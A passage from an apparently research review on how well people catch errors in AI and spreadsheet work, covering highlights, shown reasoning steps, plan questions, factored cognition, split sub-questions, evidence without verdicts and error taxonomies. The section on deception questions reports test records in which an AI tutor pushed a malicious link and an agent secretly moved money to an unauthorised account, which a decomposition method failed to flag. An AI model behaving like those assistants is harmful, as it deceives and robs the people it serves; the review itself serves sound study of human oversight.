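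That advantage may not carry over to real use. The planted errors were in the steps, so students could rely on the summary. An AI system that overlooks the second crew member might leave that person out of its summary too. The students could also have solved every problem themselves, but some people who ask an AI system for help can't.

### Highlights and wrong answers

Colour can also make reviewers worse at noticing wrong answers. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had models repeat each question with the key facts marked, then mark the same facts where they appeared in the worked answer. Readers saw these marks as matching coloured highlights. From a set of 120 answers to arithmetic and reading questions, half of them wrong, 63 students each judged ten, with up to two minutes per answer. Some students saw the highlights and others saw the same text without them.

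Students with highlights took about a quarter less time per answer, 47 seconds instead of 62. They recognised 84% of the right answers, compared with 79% for the other group. But they also accepted 45% of the wrong answers, compared with 28%, a large increase in overreliance.

If the two groups were about equal in size and the reported spread reflects differences between students, the loss on wrong answers is unlikely to be due to chance, though the small gain on right answers could easily be.

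Nguyen and colleagues estimate that highlights would still improve overall accuracy in practice, because models are usually right. By their figures, this holds once the model is right more than about 75% of the time. If it gets 90 of 100 answers right, readers with highlights would reject about 14 right answers instead of 19, but would accept four or five wrong answers instead of about three. That may suit someone who wants to work quickly, but it is a bad trade for someone checking for mistakes.

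A highlight shows that a number came from the question, but not that the model used it properly or used everything it needed. A labour calculation for the wall bid could look well supported, with "three days", "eight-hour" and "$10 per hour" all highlighted, but mistakenly include only one person's wages.

It isn't clear why colour came with better checking in one experiment and worse checking in the other. The students in Zhou and colleagues' study had no time limit and had to name the faulty step, which may have made them read more carefully. They also had the summary panel. An experiment that varied these features separately could show why the results differed.

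Linking an answer to its source doesn't always increase overreliance. *HANSEL* (2026) tested a tool that picks out evidence to help people check the answers of an AI agent that does tasks on websites. When the agent was wrong, people gave the correct answer in 67.9% of trials with the tool and 60.7% without it. When the agent was right, they did so in 96.4% of trials with the tool and 89.3% without it. The overall difference was not statistically significant, so the study is somewhat reassuring about overreliance but isn't firm evidence that the tool helps.

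Whether people agree with the conclusion may matter more than how the steps look. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people's trust in the model's output depended most on whether they agreed with it, even when the reasoning was flawed. People who agreed more also found fewer errors. Agreement could make people read less critically, or missing an error could give them less reason to disagree.

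### Spreadsheet formulas with and without steps

In 2023 Microsoft introduced FxD and ColDeco, two research tools for checking spreadsheet calculations. Both show intermediate results that a finished formula or column normally hides. In user studies of each tool, people worked with and without this help.

FxD lists the steps Excel takes to calculate a formula's value. If the wall bid were calculated in a single cell, such a list would show the labour cost of $576 (pay of $480 plus benefits of $96) and the brick cost of $480 before the total. In the *FxD* study (Drosos, Wilson and colleagues, 2023), 12 experienced Excel users looked for the faults in six formulas, three with the tool and three without, with seven minutes for each formula. The experimenters had planted the faults, basing many on questions in an online help forum.

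Participants explained 21 of 36 faults with FxD and 21 of 36 without it. They weren't significantly faster with it either. Even so, all 12 said they were likely or very likely to use the tool if Microsoft released it.

The FxD study is close to the experiment that the older spreadsheet studies lacked, because people looked for the same faults in the same formulas with the steps either shown or hidden. The contrast was weakened, however, because some participants without FxD broke the formulas into parts by hand, as experienced spreadsheet users often do. One described writing formulas "all over the place" to check each step.

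Participants also knew that every formula was faulty, so the study measured how well they could explain an error, not whether they would have noticed it. The study was small. If we treat the 36 attempts in each condition as independent, FxD would have had to raise the success rate from 58% to about 86% for the study to detect the benefit reliably.

Several participants found the list of steps too long. One formula used Excel's LET function, which gives names to intermediate values, and FxD showed a separate step for each name. One person spoke of "information overload". Participants wanted to start with an overview and open the details as needed.

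ColDeco starts with a plain-language overview that users can expand into helper columns. In *COLDECO*, Ferdowsi, Williams and colleagues tested the helper columns with 24 people, who judged four programs written by OpenAI's Codex model. Each person could use the helper columns for two of the programs, and the descriptions and grouped rows for all four. Two programs were correct, and two had bugs that affected only a few rows.

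People got 43 of 48 judgements right on the correct programs. On the faulty ones they got only 20 of 48 right, gave a wrong diagnosis 12 times and ran out of time 16 times. The faulty programs were also more complicated, so people's tendency to accept what they see doesn't explain the whole gap.

Helper columns did not improve these results. One faulty program was supposed to mark TV shows as popular if they had a high popularity score, or a high rating from enough voters. Two of 12 people diagnosed it correctly with helper columns, compared with seven of 12 without them, though the difference was not statistically significant. On the other faulty program, five people succeeded in one condition and six in the other.

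Ferdowsi and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the TV task result. The program was a chain of conditions with the bug in the last one, and people had to expand the calculation four times to reach the relevant values. People with helper columns were also significantly less confident in their answers, which the team takes as a sign that the columns had overwhelmed rather than misled them.

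Participants rated the helper columns 4.5 out of 5 for inspecting values, and one called the feature a "show-your-work button". As with FxD, people liked seeing the steps even though their results were no better.

### Checking each step before the next

Another approach is to let people correct an AI system while it works, before an early mistake affects later steps. Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, tried this with 18 people who each completed six data analysis tasks. They compared three tools:

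- A chat tool solved the whole task and then took follow-up requests.
- A stepwise tool showed its assumptions and code for one step at a time, and the user could edit both before it went on.
- A phased tool set out its assumptions for the whole task, then its plan, then its code, with all three open to editing.

The team chose tasks on which the AI reliably made two mistakes unless somebody intervened. When asked to list Nivea's five highest-rated products, for example, it missed the company's sub-brands and failed to clean up the column of ratings. The experimenter told participants that they were responsible for finding and correcting the AI's mistakes.

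In 31 of 108 attempts, people said they had finished when at least one mistake remained. The experimenter then gave hints, 13 with the chat tool, 10 with the phased tool and 8 with the stepwise tool. Participants needed fewer hints with smaller steps, but the differences were far from significant (p = 0.606). They also failed to finish four tasks with the stepwise tool, two with the phased tool and one with the chat tool. These numbers are too small to show that stepwise work slows people down, but they are a reason not to count the fewer hints as a clear gain.

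Participants found checking significantly easier with the stepwise and phased tools, and felt more in control. One participant said that when they couldn't edit the chat tool's assumptions, they would "just go with it as opposed to being critical". This suggests that people may question a step more when they can edit it.

The chat tool was a demanding comparison because it also let people see its code and inspect the intermediate tables. Participants relied most on these tables and the code, but the AI sometimes didn't produce enough tables. One person complained that the code went straight to the final result, and added a step to the plan just to display a few groups of data and check them by hand.

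People's experience of the work improved more clearly than their ability to find errors, as in the study of PISTA, the Excel add-in that pauses an agent at important steps.

### Questions about the AI's plan

A plan is shorter than the work it leads to, so it might be a good place to catch mistakes. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) ran an online experiment with 214 participants to study how people review plans. The five tasks were typical office writing, such as analysing product reviews or tidying the minutes of a council meeting. For each task, an AI system produced a plan of four or six steps and then a draft that followed it. Three plans contained a planted error, which the draft repeated. One had a wrong step, one left out an essential step and one included irrelevant steps.

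The experiment tested whether people review the work better after answering questions about the plan. One group clicked "Proceed" without answering questions. Another had to identify an assumption behind at least one step. A third chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed, and a fourth answered both kinds of question. Everyone then gave feedback on the work, and the researchers compared that feedback with the planted errors. All participants saw both the plan and the draft, so the experiment can't show whether having a plan helps.

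The group that looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty outputs, and the what-if group accepted the most. These two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from the group that only clicked "Proceed". Participants found the two questions together the most helpful, although the combination did not significantly reduce overreliance. A sensible-sounding question about a plan may therefore not help people detect errors, even if they feel that it does.

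The paper's raw and adjusted results also contradict each other in a puzzling way. In the raw results, the assumptions group gave the most accurate feedback. In a statistical model that adjusts for the task and for differences between participants, it was the least accurate, and significantly worse than the "Proceed" group. The adjusted model reverses the order of all four groups. It also shows people as more accurate on the tasks with errors, while the raw results show them as less accurate.

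Adjustment can change a result, but it would be odd for it to reverse the whole pattern of results. The researchers may have accidentally swapped the codes for accurate and inaccurate feedback when they fitted the model. If so, the adjusted analysis would support the assumptions question more strongly than the raw one does. Unless they confirm the swap, it is safer to treat the benefit as unproven.

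In separate interviews with 12 people, five concentrated on the draft, four read the plan first and three used the plan mainly for reference. The questions prompted some of them to return to steps they had skipped and to the source material. That could be useful even when the plan looks fine, because a reviewer who rereads the task might notice something missing from both the plan and the draft.

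### Steps compared with no steps

Some studies from 2026 still compare one kind of step with another. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), for example, compares an ordinary chain of thought with one designed for users. At least two other 2026 studies include a condition without a special layout of the reasoning, or without any reasoning.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) has the more direct design. Participants judge an AI system's answers to eight problems in physics, chemistry and maths. Some see only the answer, while others also see the model's reasoning or a summary of it. Half of the answers are wrong, so someone who rejects them all scores 50%. Participants earn a bonus for each correct judgement. Those who say they immediately know the answer to a problem must give it before they see the AI's. This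 makes it possible to distinguish people who can check the AI's answer against their own knowledge from those who depend on the explanation.

In a design like this, seeing the reasoning helps people check answers if they reject more of the wrong ones without also rejecting more of the right ones. A rise in trust or overall acceptance would not be enough to show this. In the highlighting experiment, for example, readers became better at accepting right answers but worse at rejecting wrong ones.

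*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) compares a standard question-and-answer format with several ways of laying out reasoning. With the standard format, 48% of responses identified a shift in the reasoning, compared with 60% and 64% for two formats that make the model's plan explicit. These two formats therefore seem to help people see where the reasoning changes, although more than a third of responses still missed the shift.

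People were much less consistent about which steps mattered. The study measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when everyone agrees and about 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. Agreement on which step gave support ranged from 0.05 to 0.48 across the formats. The standard format scored highest, and Least-to-Most, which breaks a problem into simpler sub-problems and solves them in order, scored lowest.

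Low agreement doesn't prove that people were wrong, because several steps may matter equally. In the wall bid, for example, the labour cost and the brick cost are both essential. People can also agree on the wrong step. But if reviewers have time to check only a few steps, this result gives little reason to think that splitting a problem into sub-problems will lead them to choose the same ones.

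## Experiments with separate sub-questions and evidence

In most of the experiments above, one person read all of the AI's steps. A stronger form of decomposition gives reviewers separate parts of a problem to judge or answer, then combines their results into a verdict on the whole. Reviewers of the wall bid, for example, would not each need to understand all of it. One could check the crew's 48 hours against the task, another could check the volume of the wall, and a third could check that $1,056 plus 30% comes to $1,372.80.

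This could let people review work that is too large for any one person. But it also gives a lot of power to whoever splits the problem, because reviewers see only the questions they are given.

### Judging arguments one step at a time

Researchers call this idea factored cognition. Andreas Stuhlmüller's introduction to it is dated December 2018 on the forum archive GreaterWrong. Stuhlmüller worked with Ought, a non-profit that studied whether a group of people can do complex intellectual work if each of them sees only a small part of it. Ought's experiments used people and no machine learning. Owain Evans, another member of the team, explained that they wanted to find out whether certain proposals for supervising advanced AI could work. One proposal was debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. Another was iterated amplification, in which people answer the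 small parts of hard questions and an AI system learns to imitate and extend their work.

*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) describes the organization's main test. An expert read one of Roger Ebert's film reviews and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. One example was that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then built a case for the claim, whether or not it was true. A typical case had about three smaller claims, each supported by short quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations that undermined the case.

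Some judges saw one of the smaller claims with its quotations and estimated how likely it was to be true. Others saw the main claim and estimated how likely it was to be true if all the smaller claims were. None of them read the review. At least four people judged each step, and the method accepted the main claim only if every step passed. Under this rule, false alarms add up over a long argument, just as errors do.

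Judges who saw a claim without any evidence could only guess. When judges assessed the full arguments step by step, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones. However, Ought chose the pass mark for accepting a claim after seeing the data, in order to keep false acceptances rare. With the median judgement and a pass mark of 75%, the method classified 55% of the claims correctly, little better than chance.

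The experiment also gives little evidence that splitting the main claim into smaller claims helped. In a simpler version, judges saw the main claim with a few quotations and no smaller claims. Accuracy was 65% with the best settings for that version and 69% with the full arguments, but Ought could not tell whether the two really differed.

With a more lenient pass mark, nine false claims got through, and Ought found that in eight of these cases the judges had overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The smaller claims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited about its spread, but not that the reviewer was excited because of the politics. The reviewer in fact cared about the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert couldn't point out this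 gap, because the rules allowed only quotations from the review, and the review had no sentence about what the argument had left out.

Other judges lacked context. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists, and its supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats". Anyone who read the whole review would have learned that one character had graduated from college.

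The results may not apply to other arguments. Ought's staff wrote the claims and the cases, and they chose claims that suited this kind of argument. Some judges also saw more than one step of the same argument, although Ought tried to prevent this and excluded the judgements of people who said it had affected them.

### Splitting questions between people and a model

A language model can now split the question itself and answer most of the parts. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested this with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. They selected the questions that the model was least confident about from eight existing test sets. The model split each question into subtasks, answered them and rated its confidence in each answer. Subtasks rated below 80% went to people recruited online who were not experts in the subjects. The model then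 combined all the answers into a final one.

On average, each question was split into about nine subtasks, and people had to answer 20% of them. The table compares this method with people answering the whole question unaided and with the model working alone. The counts are calculated from the percentages Xu and colleagues report for majority votes.

| Type of question | Questions | Right: people alone | Right: model alone | Right: split into subtasks |
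|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search (facts to look up) | 20 | 9 | 6 | 11 |
| QuALITY (long stories) | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 11 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| BIG-Bench (reasoning puzzles) | 46 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 12 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Deception (three sets) | 17 | 9 | 14 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 43 | 46 | 36 |

Accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than that of unaided people on QuALITY, 18 points higher on Humanity's Last Exam and 10 points higher on FACTS Search, but 41.7 points lower on GPQA. Each of these differences amounts to only two to five questions. Only the fall on deception is clearly too big to be chance. Over all 122 questions, splitting gave fewer right answers than either people or the model alone.

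The largest gain, 25 points on QuALITY, has little to do with human review. The model sent people only 0.5% of the subtasks, about one of roughly 200 it created, and the result was the same as the model's own score. The gain mostly reflects how much better GPT-5-mini was than unaided people at answering questions about long stories.

FACTS Search is better evidence for the method. Many of its questions combine several facts, such as who took up a post in the year of two other events, and a person can look up each fact without knowing the others. People received nearly half of the subtasks, and the combined answers were better than those from either the people or the model working alone. The two questions answered correctly on Humanity's Last Exam were also specialised ones that people could look up in parts. One was about a particular note in a Scarlatti sonata.

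The GPQA questions were harder to divide. Many required expert knowledge and an answer that met several conditions at once, as when working out the structure of a molecule. On some of these, the model's confidence was at least 90% on every subtask and none were sent to people, but the final answer was still wrong. A system that sends people only the subtasks on which the model's confidence is low gives them little chance to catch mistakes the model makes with high confidence.

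### Why nobody noticed the deception

In the deception questions, people read a record of an AI assistant's behaviour and had to decide whether it was suspicious. The detailed results show a fall from nine right answers out of 17 to none, although the paper's introduction reports "+0pp" for these questions, which suggests no change. Guessing would get about half of these yes-or-no questions right, so a score of zero suggests that many of the combined answers didn't address the question.

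Xu and colleagues found the reason by reading the subtasks. In one conversation about gardening, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click on a malicious link. GPT-5-mini created ten subtasks about gardening, including how to remove weeds and keep cats away. In another case, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account. GPT-5-mini created 14 subtasks about matters such as spreadsheet columns and payment checks, and answered all of them itself with high confidence. It did not create a subtask in either case to check whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

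In the third set, where an assistant might be promoting a false claim, the paper's example at least included a check of the claim. But the two subtasks given to people were about sources and other possible motives, and again neither was directly about deception.

This is an extreme case of a wrong split, in which every part can be answered correctly while the original question goes unanswered. The model working alone got 14 of the 17 questions right, so it could often recognise the deception when it considered the whole record. Xu and colleagues suggest telling the model to create subtasks that evaluate the assistant's behaviour, or showing people the full conversation with suspicious passages marked, but they haven't tested either idea.

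The paper is also inconsistent about whether people saw the model's proposed answers to the subtasks. The descriptions of the method and of the interface, which showed each answer with a confidence rating, say that they did. Two later passages say that they did not. The first version is more likely to be right because it matches the screenshot of the interface.

Xu and colleagues suggest that people relied less on the model's mistakes when they didn't see its answers. If people did see them, the experiment can't support that explanation. The split method also helped little when the model's own answer to the question was wrong. In those cases, 21% of the split method's answers were right, compared with 19% for unaided people.

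A different group in the same study saw the whole question with the model's two most likely answers and a short explanation of each. People's accuracy rose from 44% to 61% on questions the model had got right, but only from 19% to 25% on questions it had got wrong, and the smaller rise was not statistically significant. On the questions the model had got wrong, people still adopted its suggestion 61% of the time.

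### Evidence instead of verdicts

Showing people what the AI found, without its conclusion, may avoid this. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested the idea at Google DeepMind. Participants judged whether sentences written by the company's Gemini models were accurate. An AI fact-checker had already divided each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and given a verdict, so the researchers could show or hide each part of its work.

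The study compared ten conditions, with about 72 people in each, on 280 sentences for which the fact-checker had low confidence. The fact-checker's verdicts on these sentences were right only 60.5% of the time. One group worked unaided, and the others saw different parts of the fact-checker's output.

Search results with selected quotations were the only form of help that significantly improved overall accuracy. When the fact-checker's hidden verdict was right, people with this evidence were accurate 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for unaided people. When the verdict was wrong, the evidence did not reduce accuracy, which was 64.0% with it and 61.5% without help.

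People who saw the evidence, reasoning and verdicts were even more accurate when the fact-checker was right, at 86%. But when it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people with no help. The same happened when people saw only the verdict and a confidence score. A verdict shown alone had no significant harmful effect, so the harm seems to come from adding something that makes the verdict more convincing.

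A debate version showed people two opposing sets of evidence and reasoning. It caused no overreliance, but it also didn't help when the fact-checker was right. People may have ignored it, since they had twice as much text to read as in any other condition.

The successful version showed people the quotations but hid the fact-checker's reasoning and the list of separate claims into which it had divided the sentence. The result therefore supports giving reviewers evidence, but not necessarily the AI's steps.

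Jain and colleagues then accepted the fact-checker's verdict where it was confident. For the other sentences, they used the majority vote of people who had evidence. This combination was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the fact-checker alone and 89.3% when the people had no help. Some of the gain over unaided people may come from practice, because the final round was open to people who had taken part before.

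Practice mattered in a later round of experiments, where the average accuracy of unaided people across the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the low-confidence sentences, the evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing the fact-checker's full output with its verdict and confidence made people less accurate. Help that is useful to beginners may not help experienced reviewers, and may even make them less accurate.

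### Passages and explanations

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for facts an AI system extracted from documents. They asked 162 people to check 15 answers about three articles on threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third had an AI explanation of the answer.

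Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, which would suggest that the explanations did no harm. But people accepted 86.5% of the answers when they had an explanation, 71.5% when they had the article and 64.7% when they had the paragraphs. From these figures, and assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong, it is possible to work out approximate detection and false alarm rates:

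| What people saw | Wrong answers caught | Right answers marked as wrong | Average time for a correct judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 74% | 9% | 46 seconds |
| Three paragraphs | 81% | 16% | 33 seconds |
| AI explanation | 41% | 2% | 25 seconds |

People who saw an explanation missed more than half of the wrong answers. Their overall accuracy still looked good because most answers were right and they accepted nearly all of those.

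The experiment was a severe test of explanations. Irons and colleagues asked a model to write plausible wrong answers and then to justify each answer, right or wrong. They told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. Sometimes the model pointed out the mistake anyway, but often people read an argument for a false answer without access to the article. An explanation that argued both for and against the answer might have done less harm.

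For simple answers, such as a location, people were about equally accurate whether they had the full article, selected paragraphs or an explanation. For lists and summaries, people with the full article did significantly better than those with an explanation. They also did somewhat better than those with the paragraphs, but that difference could be due to chance. A short selection of evidence can leave out the sentence that would have revealed a mistake, so reviewers need a way to open the whole source from the selection.

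People don't always use the evidence available to them. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which people clicked on an AI system's sources only 22% to 28% of the time. In the paper's own experiment, 208 people assessed an AI fact-checker and could open the documents behind its verdict with one click. Participants rated the documents the most useful source of information, whether or not the AI was right, but used them less when they also had a written explanation.

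The task people are given affects what they read. In an early trial, Warren and colleagues asked people whether each claim was true and set no time limit. They often concentrated on the documents and ignored the AI's verdict and explanation. Because the researchers wanted to study how people use AI, they added a time limit and asked instead whether people would use the AI's prediction or do more research. Someone who wants careful checking could ask reviewers whether each claim is true instead of whether they accept the AI's answer.

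### The reviewer's own answer

People could also commit to an answer before they see the AI's, an approach known as cognitive forcing. Warren and colleagues and Jain and colleagues both cite earlier research in favour of it. Reviewers have to think about the problem before a fluent answer can influence them.

He, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance*, combined it with decomposition. Their 233 participants judged ten claims using passages from Wikipedia. Each claim contained three smaller facts, and the researchers used only claims that the AI had split correctly. The AI's verdict was right for seven claims and wrong for three. Participants answered first, then saw the AI's verdict and could change their answer.

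What differed was how people reached their first answer and how much of the AI's work they saw afterwards. These averages follow from the results for each claim:

| Before the AI's verdict | With the AI's verdict | Accuracy when AI was right | Accuracy when AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the whole claim | No steps | 86% | 34% | 71% |
| Judge the whole claim | AI's steps | 86% | 24% | 67% |
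| Judge each smaller fact | AI's steps | 80% | 34% | 66% |
| Judge each fact and rate the passages | AI's steps | 74% | 32% | 62% |

In this study, one of the few to directly compare showing an AI's steps with hiding them, seeing the steps made people worse at resisting the AI's mistakes. People who first answered correctly and then saw a wrong verdict from the AI kept their answer 73% of the time without the steps and 47% of the time with them.

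Judging the smaller facts first seems to have undone this harm, since people in that group kept their right answers 65% of the time. But it also made them less accurate when the AI was right. He and colleagues conclude that the method can help when the AI is misleading. But on the three claims where the AI was wrong, this group's average accuracy was the same as that of the group that saw no steps. They did better on two of the claims and much worse on the third.

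Asking people to rate the passages as well increased their mental effort and lowered their accuracy, although it was meant to make them more careful. Among those who judged the smaller facts, the half who judged them more accurately also did better at judging the whole claims (70% against 58%). Judging the parts well may help people judge the whole, or some people may be better at both.

Everyone in this experiment answered before seeing the AI's verdict, so it can't show how much answering first helped, but other research suggests it may have. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) describes five experiments in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions about films and could always decline to answer. When they had AI advice available, they almost stopped declining, even though the advice was usually wrong, and they were right less often. Paying people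 for accuracy made them follow the advice less, but they still declined far less often than people without AI.

A reviewer's "I don't know" is useful because it shows where someone needs to find a source or ask an expert. Reviewers may be more willing to say it before they see a confident answer from an AI. In He and colleagues' experiment, people could mark a fact as uncertain at first but had to choose true or false once they had the AI's verdict.

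### What to ask reviewers to do

Evidence without a verdict has the best support of the features these experiments tested. It helped inexperienced people in Jain and colleagues' study, and in Irons and colleagues' study, people caught far more errors with passages than with explanations. The case for separate sub-questions is weaker. They seem to suit facts that people can look up independently, but not questions that require a judgement of the whole. Asking for the reviewer's own answer first is a sensible precaution, but these experiments don't show how much it adds.

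For the wall bid, a reviewer could receive the original task and the question "How many hours of work must the bid pay for?" before seeing any of the AI's figures. It is safer if a person, not the AI, writes such questions from the task, and if at least one reviewer judges the complete bid against the task.

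## Which kinds of error reviewers miss

Some errors are much harder for reviewers to find than others, however the work is presented. When reviewers find 60% of errors on average, nearly all of them may be catching the typing mistakes while most overlook missing items.

### Mechanical, logic and omission errors

Many spreadsheet researchers use a classification that Raymond Panko and Richard Halverson published in 1996. Panko (2008), in *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors*, explains that it divides the errors that make a final figure wrong into three classes:

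| Class | What goes wrong | Spreadsheet example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical | A slip in typing or pointing | The author of the wall bid types a height of 16 feet instead of 6 | A formula for the cost of apples reads the column next to the right one |
| Logic | A wrong method, or a formula that doesn't carry out the right one | The 30% markup applies only to the brick | A model divides monthly sales by 12 to get a monthly average |
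| Omission | Something the problem required is missing | The bid pays only one of the two crew members | An agent lists three of the eight codes for housebound patients |

The apples and the medical codes come from the tests by Grossman and colleagues and by Garre and colleagues. The AI example of a logic error is invented.

Logic errors also differ in how easily one person can prove them to another. Lorge and Solomon used the name "Eureka" for errors that are obvious once pointed out. For example, if a formula adds the wall's thickness instead of multiplying by it and gives a volume of 122 cubic feet, anyone who sees the formula will agree that it is wrong. A language model that writes 48 × $10 = $408 has made the same kind of error, because anyone can show the mistake with a calculator.

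Panko and Halverson noticed another kind of error while watching students build spreadsheets in groups. Sometimes one member pointed out a real error and the others ignored the warning. The researchers named these "Cassandra" errors, after the prophet in Greek legend whom nobody believed. In the wall bid, an accountant might treat the 30% margin as a share of the price and defend a bid of $1,509 as normal accounting usage. Similarly, an AI model might attribute a rise in sales to a price cut when the period after the cut included Christmas. A reviewer who objects may be right but can't prove it by checking the arithmetic.

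Galletta and colleagues divided errors by the knowledge a person needs to avoid or find them. Domain errors are mistakes about the subject, such as accounting, and device errors are mistakes in using the computer or the spreadsheet program. Powell and colleagues illustrate the difference with depreciation, the fall in an asset's value over time. Someone who misunderstands depreciation makes a domain error, while someone who understands it but gives Excel's depreciation function the wrong cell makes a device error.

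In Kazemitabaar and colleagues' Nivea task, missing the sub-brands was roughly a domain error, and failing to clean up the ratings was roughly a device error.

### What a finished spreadsheet doesn't reveal

These classes describe how an error came about, but a reviewer normally sees only the result. Powell and colleagues object that nobody can tell what caused an error in a nested formula, and the same objection applies to many other errors. An experimenter watching the author work may be able to tell a typing mistake from a misunderstanding, but an auditor who opens the file a year later can't. Powell and colleagues therefore want auditors to use only categories they can observe.

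The classification worked consistently in the laboratory. Panko and Halverson each checked the spreadsheets from one experiment and found the same 209 errors. They disagreed about how to classify only one mistake, which appeared in three spreadsheets. The students had added expenses to revenue instead of subtracting them. One researcher called this a logic error and the other called it mechanical, and they settled on mechanical after a discussion. Their agreement shows that two people can apply the labels in the same way, but not that the labels identify the true causes. Some of the three students may have pressed the wrong key, while others may have misunderstood the calculation.

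Panko later found a problem with the mechanical class, which combined slips of the hand with lapses of memory. In income statements that 82 students built, slips made up 19% of all errors and lapses 22%, for a mechanical total of 41%. Many lapses happened while students were reading a series of unit costs for labour and materials covering two years, which seems to have been more than they could hold in mind. Such a lapse can leave an ordinary-looking number in the cell.

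The objection is even stronger for AI output. A language model doesn't point at cells with a mouse, so a formula that is one column off only looks like a pointing error. For AI work, it is safer to use the three classes to describe what is wrong in the output, without assuming what caused it.

### Detection by type

The broadest distinction is between errors in the plan and errors in carrying it out. In a study by Aurigemma and Panko, reviewers looking for other students' accidental errors found 69% of execution errors, in which the author planned a formula or number correctly but entered it wrongly. They found only 48% of planning errors, in which the intention was already wrong. Based on the study's totals, these rates are roughly 24 of 35 execution errors and 30 of 62 planning errors. The difference falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, but other studies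 found a difference in the same direction.

In Panko's experiment, the 60 students caught nearly 90% of typing and pointing errors in short formulas, but a far smaller share of logic errors, omissions, and mechanical errors in long formulas.

Teo and Lee-Partridge found a similar order. Powell and colleagues report that students in that study detected mechanical errors most easily, then logic and omission errors, and then risky practices such as jamming. Practice improved detection of logic and omission errors more than detection of mechanical errors. Perhaps people need little training to recognise a typing mistake, but have to learn to ask whether a method is right or something is missing.

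### Anderson's fifteen errors

Anderson's experiment with 65 experienced users gives the most detailed results. Panko's 2016 review reports 14 planted errors, three with detection rates below 10% and half with rates below 40%. The full list in Aurigemma and Panko's paper has 15 errors, seven with rates below 40%. No error's detection rate reached 60%, and Panko says no participant found every error.

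With 65 reviewers, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, so small differences between errors mean little. The large differences are still informative:

- A typing mistake in a formula, 25 instead of the cell reference C25, had a detection rate of 55%, but a typing mistake in the data had only 32%. The first looks strange beside formulas that use references. A wrong number looks like any other number unless the reviewer compares it with its source.
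- Only 38% of reviewers noticed a formula that added where it should have multiplied, although this is easy to prove once someone sees it. An error can therefore be a Eureka error and still escape most reviewers.
- Only 17% noticed a sum of values that should not have been added together. The formula itself may work perfectly, so the reviewer has to know what the numbers stand for.
- Two errors involved COUNTIF, an Excel function that counts the cells meeting a condition. Reviewers found one 51% of the time and the other 8% of the time, so the function alone doesn't explain the difficulty.

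Only 15% found the number stored as text, while auditing programs, which can read the cell's type directly, scored 82% on it.

The error that reviewers found most often, at 58%, was labeled "omits a variable". The label probably refers to a formula that left out an input that still appeared elsewhere on the sheet. For example, a wall bid might include a cell marked "People: 2" that no formula uses. The unused cell gives reviewers a clue they wouldn't have if the bid never mentioned the crew size, so the high detection rate may not contradict the evidence that omissions are hard to detect.

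Aurigemma and Panko note that Anderson planted few errors that took knowledge of the subject to find, and few that left out required logic. His average detection rate of 37% might have been lower if he had planted more of them.

### Rules, data and formulas

Howe and Simkin used different categories, based on what a reviewer can see in the spreadsheet. They gave 228 students a workbook of payroll and office expenses. It contained clerical errors such as misspelt labels, broken company rules such as overtime for an employee who wasn't entitled to it, data entry errors such as negative values, and formula errors. Bishop and McDaid (2008), in *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction*, adapted the workbook for 34 accounting and finance students and 13 professionals. Their figures count the errors that people corrected:

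| Type of error | Howe and Simkin's students | Bishop and McDaid's students | Bishop and McDaid's professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerical | 66% | 11% | 17% |
| Broken rule | 60% | 65% | 85% |
| Data entry | 72% | 63% | 68% |
| Formula | 54% | 63% | 79% |

In their paper on auditing, Powell and colleagues report that Howe and Simkin found formula errors significantly harder to detect than other errors. In their critical review, they report that Howe and Simkin's regression found no significant determinants of detection rates by error type. These findings can both be true because, as the auditing paper explains, Howe and Simkin were looking for demographic factors that might explain people's ability to find errors. Those factors could have failed to predict who would find more errors of a given type, even if that type was harder for the whole group. The detection rates that Bishop and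 McDaid quote fit this reading, since the rate for formula errors is the lowest.

However, the quoted rates don't fit Howe and Simkin's overall figure of 67%. Bishop and McDaid describe their workbook as almost identical to the original, with six fewer clerical errors and five more errors of other kinds. Their workbook had 26 formula errors, so the original should have had at least 21 among its 43 errors. With that many formula errors, the four rates could average no more than about 62%. Howe and Simkin may have calculated the overall figure differently, or one of the numbers may be wrong, so the finding that formula errors were hardest deserves only moderate confidence.

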